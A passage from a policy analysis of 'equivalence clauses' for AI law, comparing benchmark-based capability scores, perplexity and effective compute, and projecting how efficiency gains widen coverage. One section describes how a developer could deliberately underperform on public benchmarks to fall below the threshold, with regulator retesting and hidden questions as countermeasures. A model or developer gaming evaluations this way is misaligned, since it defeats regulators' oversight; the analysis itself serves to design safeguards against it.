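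Someone could train the reference model now. At the 2024 price, the computation would cost about $70 million, which is affordable in a lawsuit between a government and a large AI company. But the researchers would have to choose the data, the algorithms and the amount of post-training before they started, and the two sides would disagree about each. A legislature could remove the largest source of disagreement by stating in the clause whether the reference model has reasoning training, since that choice has about the same effect as using ten times the compute, which is twice the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4.

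## Using a real model and a set of benchmarks as the reference

If the reference is a real model, a regulator can run it and the new model on the same tests. The most detailed plan for doing so is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the studies the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025. It combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compares that with the number for a chosen reference model. The proposal is the researchers' own, not the Commission's, and it leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

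### From four scores to one

The proposal recommends six benchmarks. A worked example uses four of them:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with ten answer options per question
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks

The other two, shortened versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning projects.

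Hobbhahn and his colleagues ran the four benchmarks on 33 models. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Principal component analysis is a standard way to extract such a shared pattern. If each model is plotted as a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark, the points form an elongated cloud, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. The researchers use a model's position along that direction as the measure of its general capability.

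To calculate it, one subtracts the average score *m* on each benchmark from the model's score *x*, divides by the spread *s* of the scores, multiplies by a weight *w* that the analysis supplies, and adds up the results:

score = Σ w × (x − m) / s

The averages, spreads and weights stay the same once the table is complete, so the calculation reduces to a formula that anyone can use:

score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

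P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, all as fractions between 0 and 1. The constant at the end gives an average model in the table a score of zero. The coefficients differ mainly because results vary more on some benchmarks than on others. After adjustment for this, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26%.

The method comes from research on observational scaling laws, which use existing models, rather than a newly trained series, to relate compute to performance. A 2024 study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, as described by Hobbhahn and colleagues, found that three components explained 97% of the variation in models' capabilities and that such measures rise in step with the logarithm of compute. That link to compute makes the approach attractive for an equivalence clause. In the worked example, though, the first component explains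 only 69% of the variation (the next two explain 18% and 6%), so the score misses almost a third of the differences between models.

### Which models would pass

The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. Its score of 0.99 becomes the threshold.

Suppose a developer's model scores 0.70, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90 on the four benchmarks. The formula gives 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.27 + 1.78 − 5.25, or about 1.25, so the model is covered. A second model with scores of 0.60, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.88 gets about 0.67, so it is not covered. The table lists these two invented models alongside three real ones.

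| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Matches GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.25 | yes |
| Second invented model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.67 | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 | reference |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 | no |

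(The scores of the real models come from unrounded coefficients. The rounded formula gives DeepSeek-V3 1.81.)

DeepSeek-V3 passes easily, although its training compute was only about a third of the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B fails despite using more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and the AI Act would cover it only through the compute presumption. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Epoch AI also puts below 10^25 FLOP, scores 2.53. So the test identifies the efficient models that an equivalence clause is meant to cover.

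The full formula may be more complicated than a law needs. Hobbhahn and his colleagues offer a simplified version with scores between 0 and 1 and nearly equal weights. GPT-4o's plain average over the four benchmarks is 63.8%. Nine models, including GPT-4o, reach that average, and they are the same nine that reach 0.99 on the full formula. A legislature would probably do better with the average, because a developer can check it without data on the other models in the table.

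The choice of reference matters far more than the choice of formula:

| Reference model | Score to match | Models that match, out of 33 | DeepSeek-V3 covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 13 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | yes |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | no |

The study calls GPT-4o an arbitrary choice for February 2025 and lists o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic by July. The table includes neither, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1. If that were the reference, the clause would no longer cover DeepSeek-V3. The study leaves the choice of reference to the enforcement authority, to be made on legal, policy and risk grounds. This seems right, because no statistical method can determine how capable a model must be before a law should apply to it.

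The law would also have to name a version of the reference model. The study dates its entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lists GPT-4o without a date, and OpenAI released several versions under that name.

Hobbhahn and his colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months, so that the threshold continues to separate the most advanced models from the rest. Regular revision suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the best models at the time. A clause with a date anchor would instead have to keep GPT-4o, or whichever 2024 model the legislature chose, as its permanent reference.

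### Testing in stages

Most developers would not have to run every test. The proposal has three steps, with percentages that are only illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing.
2. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and testing ends for models below 40% and 45% respectively.
3. The remaining models take the other benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and receive a combined score.

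Testing would stop at the first step for the second invented model. It would also stop there for a model with scores of 0.64, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, even though that model's combined score would be 2.33, far above the threshold. A small model trained mostly to reason could have roughly these scores, because small models tend to know fewer facts. Lower cutoffs in the first two steps would reduce the problem with little downside.

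A benchmark qualifies for the set only if it is widely accepted, measures general ability or adds a missing skill, and still distinguishes the best models from one another. It must also be public and affordable to run. The proposal suggests a rough limit of $1,000 and three days of one person's work per benchmark. Developers would follow exact instructions, running MMLU-Pro once and averaging three runs of each of the other question sets.

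The example shows why the instructions need care. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used to teach DeepSeek-V3 some of its skills, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The study acknowledges this fault and describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a score of 73.3% on MATH-level-5, which is higher than DeepSeek-V3's and can hardly be right. Errors like these can affect every model's score, because the averages, spreads and weights are calculated from the whole table.

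A developer might also make its model underperform on purpose. Under an equivalence clause, a low score means fewer duties, and a developer can use a public formula to work out exactly how low the score must be. The first invented model would fall outside the clause if it scored eight points lower on GPQA-diamond. It would also fall outside if it scored just over five points lower on MMLU-Pro, because testing would then end at the first step.

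Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose those who did. The detailed instructions for question sets leave little room to run them badly, though agent tests leave more. If the regulator got a much better result with the method the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result would count. They also suggest hidden test questions, and they expect reputation to discourage cheating because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model.

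The regulator's power to repeat the test is the strongest of these safeguards, as long as the regulator has access to the model. Reputation is a weaker safeguard because a company can advertise its results on other benchmarks, and a company that keeps a model for internal use doesn't need to attract customers for it.

### How stable the score is

The study tests the method by altering the data and checking whether the ranking of the models changes. It reports the results as Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Tau can be converted into the number of pairs of models that switch order, out of 528 possible pairs among 33 models.

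Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points in every score reverse the order of 9 pairs, and errors of 5 points reverse 23. Removing one benchmark reverses 18 to 23 pairs, and removing two reverses 31 to 53, depending on which are removed. The ranking barely changes when the analysis uses 13 randomly chosen models instead of 33.

Hobbhahn and his colleagues consider this robust enough for practical purposes. It is robust enough for ranking the models, but a law also needs a model near the threshold to stay on the same side of it. Independent errors of 2.5 points on each of the four benchmarks shift the combined score by about 0.13. Mistral Large is only 0.05 below GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is 0.12 above it, so such errors could move either model across the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has a margin of 0.83, more than six times the typical error. A regulator could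 repeat the tests for any model within about 0.25 of the threshold and accept the first result for the rest.

The stated limitations are more basic. The study doesn't fully establish what the first component means, and the available models and benchmarks keep changing, which can affect the result. The score is also only as general as the tests behind it, so a set of mathematics problems would provide little information about other abilities.

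### Epoch AI's capability scale

Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and the study had to fill a few gaps with estimates. The scale by Ho and colleagues, which the previous section used to place o1-mini and GPT-5, tolerates gaps. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

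score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4o, with a capability of 1.77, should therefore score 85% on it, and GPT-5, with 2.65, should score 93%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4o only 7%. The same gap in capability can therefore produce a small or large difference in scores, depending on the test.

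Ho and his colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that link their tests, provided each has results on at least four benchmarks. This helps regulators, because developers choose which results they publish and old models eventually become unavailable.

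The scale fits the benchmark scores well but not precisely. On average, it explains 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also explains 85% of the variation in how long a task a model can complete (measured by the time people need for it), which was not part of the fit. Individual benchmarks typically explain 62% of that variation.

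Six models appear in both the study for the Joint Research Centre and the published list of capabilities on Epoch AI's scale. Both rank o3-mini highest of the six, followed by o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They disagree only about the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini, which are almost tied on Epoch AI's scale. Because the two methods are quite different, this agreement is some evidence that there is a general capability for them to measure.

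### Turning performance back into compute

These scales produce scores, while a compute threshold is a number of operations. Effective compute connects the two. It is the amount of compute that developers would have needed to reach the same performance with an earlier year's methods.

The calculation needs a line that relates capability to compute for models of the reference year. By the estimates in the previous section, a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP and no reasoning training would score about 2.0 on Epoch AI's scale, and ten times more compute would add about 0.4. Reading the line backward gives:

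effective compute = 10^26 × 10^((C − 2.0) / 0.4)

A model that scores 1.8 has an effective compute of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, below a 10^26 threshold. For o1-mini, which scores 2.16, the effective compute is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 25 times what Epoch AI thinks its training took.

The conversion to effective compute doesn't change who is covered, so every doubt about the reference still applies. If the reference includes reasoning training and scores 2.4, o1-mini's effective compute drops to 2.5 × 10^25 and the model is exempt.

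Far from the threshold, the estimates also depend heavily on the slope of the line. GPT-5's effective compute is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP with a slope of 0.4 and 1.5 × 10^28 with a slope of 0.3. The difference wouldn't matter for a single threshold, since GPT-5 exceeds it either way, but it would matter for a law with several tiers of duties. The main benefit of effective compute is that a legislature can keep using a threshold it has already agreed on.

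The gap between actual and effective compute now affects the most advanced models too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, many of them far less. They include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A law with a 10^26 FLOP threshold and no equivalence clause would not apply to those models. An equivalence clause that used GPT-4o or a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP as its reference would cover the ones at the frontier.

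### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, and it is another way of expressing loss:

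perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. Altman and Brockman wanted to slow the most advanced models, not to catch efficient ones, but both purposes require a measure of capability that works across companies.

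Using perplexity would solve one problem for an equivalence clause, because experts could estimate the loss of a hypothetical model trained with 10^26 operations more confidently than its benchmark scores. The clause could then cover any model whose loss is at or below that estimate.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

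The first is that loss doesn't register what a model learns after pre-training, through reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The later o3 had roughly the same loss as well and scored 149, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores only 137. (Anthropic's index is its own version of the one that Epoch AI publishes, with many private benchmarks added, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. They are close, though. Epoch AI gives o1 about 143 and o3 about 147.)

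If an equivalence clause used GPT-4.5 as the reference and compared models by loss, it would exempt o3, even though o3 is more capable. A model with the same loss as the reference would not cause this problem, because the clause would cover it.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. This resembles deliberately failing benchmarks, but it would hurt the developer less, because customers never see the underlying model's loss and so can't take a high loss as a sign of poor quality. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable.

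The remaining objection is that a limit on loss alone would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. An equivalence clause would create the same incentive for any developer trying to stay just outside its scope.

Ivanov measured how fast a standard based on loss would go out of date. He took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and related each model's score on Epoch AI's index to its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. If that rate held for three years, a new model with the same loss as the reference model would score about 21 points higher, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to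 closed models.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens and on its training data, both of which differ between developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase, which no other company could use. The figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

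This difficulty looks solvable. Ivanov corrected for the different tokens and got much the same result with ordinary web text, code and a mixture of other data. A regulator with access to the models could do the same with private text. But whatever text it used, this method would not show what a model learned from reinforcement learning. Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss together with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This suggests that an equivalence clause would still need tests of the finished model.

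### Equal scores and unequal dangers

Any single score hides differences between models, because a strength in one subject offsets a weakness in another. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost tied on the Joint Research Centre study's formula, at 1.83 and 1.78, but DeepSeek-V3 scores ten points higher on MATH-level-5 and Claude scores more than five points higher on HumanEval.

None of the four benchmarks tests a dangerous ability directly. GPQA-diamond includes biology and chemistry, but knowing the answers to exam questions is different from helping someone make a weapon. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, but one removes all research on dangerous pathogens from its training data. Few benchmark questions depend on that research, so both models would get nearly the same score, and an equivalence clause would treat them alike. Conversely, a developer could train a mediocre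 model intensively on breaking into computer networks, and its general score would hardly change.

Ho and his colleagues found signs of such specialization in the residuals, the differences between the scores their scale predicts and the scores models get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and his colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text with other media. Specialization in code matters here because programming skill is closely related to skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, one of the dangers that legislators worry about most.

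Whether this objection rules out a single number depends on how the law uses it. Under SB 1047, a match would only have required the developer to look for hazardous capabilities and take precautions. The company that removed the pathogen research would have had the tolerable burden of running some tests, which would have shown its model to be safer. A single number is much less suitable for deciding that a model is dangerous or for restricting its release.

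A mediocre model that is good at hacking is the harder case, because it is never given the tests. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would also cover many harmless models. Adding a short list of tests for dangerous abilities, and covering any model that matches the reference model on one of them, would be more precise. Chess programs and image tools would still not be covered, since they wouldn't do well on those tests. But this would no longer be a pure equivalence clause, and someone would have to test models that are otherwise exempt.

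Critics of benchmarks also object that scores only rank models. A model that scores 80% is better than one that scores 70%, but nobody can say how much better, and ten points near the top of a test may mean far more than ten points in the middle. This objection applies less to an equivalence clause than to most uses of benchmarks, because the clause depends only on whether one model is at least as good as another. It does apply to effective compute and to any fixed margin for "similar" performance, since both depend on the size of the gap between models.

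### When the benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, became saturated in five years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

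The benchmarks in the Joint Research Centre study have also become saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval was saturated. By 2026, the leading models all scored between 91% and 95% on GPQA-diamond, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*. In the formula, that range corresponds to 0.13 points, which is no more than the ordinary measurement error.

The study's rule would probably retire benchmarks too late. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. With a maximum of 100%, GPQA-diamond would not count as saturated at 95%, and MMLU never would. The regulator can lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions, but only after finding them.

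The harm from saturation depends on the reference model, and it is very small if the reference is fixed at GPT-4o. A model that scores 95% on every benchmark is better than GPT-4o, and the old tests still separate the models near the threshold. The greater risk over time is that test questions leak into training data. Small models could then score well from memory, and the clause would cover models that aren't equivalent to GPT-4o. Hidden questions would help, provided the regulator had also run GPT-4o on them while that model was still available.

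A standard that follows the best current models, like the EU's, can't avoid saturation, because the models being compared are always at the top of the range. The highest possible score on the study's formula is 4.90. If the best model scored 4.7 and a cheaper rival 4.6, the regulator couldn't tell from the scores whether the two were equally capable or a generation apart. It would have to introduce harder benchmarks, calculate new weights and test the reference model again.

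Epoch AI's scale makes it easier to move from old benchmarks to new ones, because models tested on both connect the two. But the scale is least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that few models do well on these at first, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the S-shaped curve, and the scale probably overestimates their difficulty.

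## How efficiency gains widen the clause's coverage each year

A clause with a fixed reference model covers more models every year, even if nobody amends it, because developers need less and less compute to match that model. This creeping coverage is the main reason critics give for thinking that an equivalence clause would eventually burden small developers. How quickly it happens depends on how fast training methods improve, and researchers' many estimates of that rate vary widely.

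### The arithmetic of creep

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor g every year. After n years, a clause anchored to 10^26 FLOP in 2024 reaches models trained with

10^26 / g^n FLOP.

If g is 3, the clause covers models trained with as little as about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. If g is 10, the threshold falls to 10^23 by 2027, the amount the European Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

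These figures are for a developer of average efficiency. An inefficient developer could use several times more compute and still fall short of the reference model, while a very efficient one could match it with less. So in 2027 the clause would leave out some models trained with more than 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and cover a few trained with less.

The cost of matching the reference model falls faster than the compute, because chips also improve. If a dollar buys h times more computation each year, then:

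cost after n years = cost in 2024 / (g × h)^n

For its projection of model counts in 2025, Epoch AI assumed that h was about 1.3, close to an earlier estimate of 1.4. With h at 1.35 and g at 3, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 costs about $1.5 million in 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher h of 1.49 a year since 2023, which lowers the 2027 cost to $1.1 million. If g is also raised to 10, the cost falls to about $30,000.

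The choice of g therefore matters far more than the choice of h, because it determines whether by 2027 the clause covers only well-funded start-ups or also doctoral students.

### Estimates of g

Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in 2024. Its study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That makes g about 2.7, which most people round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on this study and gives its range for g as roughly 2 to 6.

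That range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, also concedes that its method was flawed because it assumed all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. In that case, g would be only about 1.13, and by 2027 the clause would cover models only down to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

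Two other measurements are also near 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a halving time of nine months for image classifiers, and a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on GPQA-diamond, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The second figure comes from a small number of models over a short period, and it measures the cost of using a model, which can fall while the cost of training one stays the same.

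A more basic problem with using the historical estimate to judge how much the clause's coverage has widened since 2024 is that it counts only gains in the main training run and ends before reasoning models appeared. An equivalence clause covers any model that performs well enough, whatever the reason, including post-training and distillation.

Ho and colleagues produced a newer estimate with the capability scale described in the previous section. They first looked at Meta's Llama models, because each generation used one training recipe at several sizes, and measured how much capability rises with compute alone. The average was 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). They then looked at the most capable models of each period and found that better methods accounted for 0.297 units of progress a year. Dividing one by the other gives

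g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is the 0.168, which comes from three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family alone implies a g of 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. With statistical error included, the range is about 1 to 50. Ho and his colleagues also repeated the calculation for the models that used compute most efficiently, instead of the most capable ones, and got about 9. That figure is more relevant to a clause, since the most efficient developers are the first to match the reference model using compute below the threshold. But it leaves out distilled models, which a clause would cover.

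The post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, by Aaron Scher, comes closest to measuring creep directly. Scher divided an index that averages ten benchmarks into levels. For each level, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the median g across levels was 16 and a weighted average was 57. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, and some of the lines went through only two models, so the method is very noisy. Scher guessed that g would be 20 the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

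One commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high numbers. Scher removed them and got 16 and 44, and the commenter accepted that the objection was wrong. Some of his other objections still hold. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. He still agreed that 3 was too low, and predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over the next year on Scher's measure.

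The objection about tuning is weaker here than in general. A model tuned to common benchmarks may be less capable than its scores suggest, but a clause that measures performance by those benchmarks would still cover it.

Mertens and colleagues show why average efficiency gains differ so much from the most extreme ones. Improvements shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between the study's first period, centered on spring 2023, and its last, centered on late 2024. That is a factor of about 3.5 a year. But the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest fixed score shrank 50-fold in little more than two years, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, the drop was about 8,000-fold. The lower rate is a better guide to when the clause will cover a typical start-up, and the higher rates are a better guide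 to how small a covered model can be.

In February 2026 Ho's best guess of g for all kinds of training was 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash offers a rough check. If it performs about as well as GPT-5, a developer using 2024 methods, including reasoning training, would have needed around 4 × 10^26 FLOP to match it. Two years later, DeepSeek used at most 4.3 × 10^24, about a hundredth as much. That also implies a g of 10, although for an unusually efficient developer. Epoch AI derives a lower g, 2 to 5, from OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU.

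### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates treat g as the same for large and small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade, and found that together the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100. Epoch AI's historical estimate implies a factor of 22,000 over the same period.

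Most of the difference seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The main one is the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. When Gundlach and his colleagues extrapolated their results to the large training runs of 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI points out that this is a very long extrapolation. The experiments also didn't test better data or post-training, which may account for much of the recent progress.

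If the finding holds, creep should slow over time. Suppose each year brings a new method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten at 10^26 FLOP and not at all at 10^20, with the savings shrinking steadily in between. The first method lowers the compute needed to match the reference model to 10^25 FLOP. From there, the second saves only a factor of 6.8, and the third a factor of 5. After three years the clause reaches down to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the level it would reach if g stayed at 10.

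*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this pattern is permanent. Developers were scaling up their runs, which may be why they found methods that favor large ones. If compute became scarce, they might put more effort into methods that work well on small runs.

Gundlach and his colleagues also show that a measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. In their example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gets about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but makes no yearly gain on ordinary Transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are. A rate measured from the methods of 2012 therefore can't simply be applied to a clause anchored to 2024.

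| Estimate | What it covers | g | Compute the clause reaches in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | training methods to 2023, without better data | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | main training runs, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | the most capable models, without distillation | 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | all training, a best guess | 10 | 10^23 |
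| Scher | the cheapest model at each level, a best guess | 20 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A value of 3 is probably too low for the years since 2024, because it leaves out post-training and distillation. Distillation is especially helpful for matching an old reference model, since stronger models to distill from are easy to find by then. The best single guess seems to be about 10, but a legislature shouldn't adopt a clause that works only if that guess is right.

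Using a reference model without reasoning training, rather than one with it, lowers the compute needed to match the reference by about a factor of ten. This widens the clause's coverage from the start by as much as two years of efficiency gains would if g is 3, or one year if g is 10.

### Coverage under three designs

A plain compute threshold also covers more models over time, as developers spend more and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that their training cost is rising 3.5-fold a year.

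Epoch AI extrapolates such trends to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The figures are about 10 and 60 if investment stalls, and 80 and 500 if it booms. The projection counts a model and its post-trained variants once, so a law that treated each variant as a separate model would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

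The number of models known to exceed 10^26 FLOP is well below the projection. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but only two above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude is speculative. Grok 4 has since passed 10^26, and GPT-4.5 probably exceeds it too, based on Epoch AI's later guess about its cost. In July 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

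Secrecy must explain part of the shortfall, because developers now publish little about their training runs, but some of it is real. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that a leading developer doesn't need to cross that threshold. On the public evidence, 30 models by January 2027 looks too high, and the low scenario of about 10 looks closer.

A standard that follows the most advanced models differs from both because its bar rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a model drops out of coverage unless its developer replaces it. The number of covered models depends on how close the leading models are to one another. When Ho and colleagues published their scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A law that treated models that close as equivalent would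 have covered about ten, and would keep covering about ten if the leading models stayed that close.

The designs differ most in which developers they eventually reach. The table below shows how long it takes for the law to cover a developer of average efficiency that spends the same amount on computation for each new model. The figures are based on Heim and Koessler's estimate that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million in 2024, and on the assumption that prices keep falling at the latest rate.

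| Spending per model | Compute above 10^26 | Fixed 2024 reference, g = 3 | Fixed 2024 reference, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| $1 million | 10.7 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| $100,000 | 16.4 years | 4.4 years | 2.4 years |

Nobody can predict chip prices 16 years ahead, but the estimate's order of magnitude is still useful. A compute threshold without the clause also eventually covers small developers, but much later. A standard based on the most advanced models might never cover them if the leading developers keep raising their spending.

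### Whether creep is a fault

Critics of this widening coverage argue that legislators accept demanding duties because they expect only a few rich companies to bear them. Written safety protocols, protection against theft and outside scrutiny add relatively little to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on a model, but they could cost a start-up or university more than the $1 million it spends on its own model.

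The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It adds that a category with hundreds of models no longer singles out the exceptional ones that justified a special law. It also criticizes definitions that miss capable models, so it objects to fixed definitions in general.

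Supporters of the clause reply that lower training costs don't make a dangerous ability any safer. If a model trained for $100 million in 2024 could help someone build a biological weapon, a model with the same ability that costs $1 million in 2027 is arguably worse, because many more people can afford to train it. Mertens and colleagues also note that falling costs make misuse easier, although not necessarily with the most advanced models.

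Both sides may be right about different reference models. The supporters' argument assumes that the 2024 reference model was dangerous. If it was harmless, then every model the clause comes to cover as efficiency improves is harmless too.

A small developer's model may also add little to the danger that already exists. Abilities that appear in leading models tend to reach openly available ones within a year. By 2027, anyone who wants a model as good as the 2024 reference can probably download one, so regulating a start-up that trains another would achieve little. This objection is weaker if the clause has been in force since 2024, because it would have covered the earlier open models before their release, but it still applies to a clause that a legislature adopts in 2027 with the same 2024 reference.

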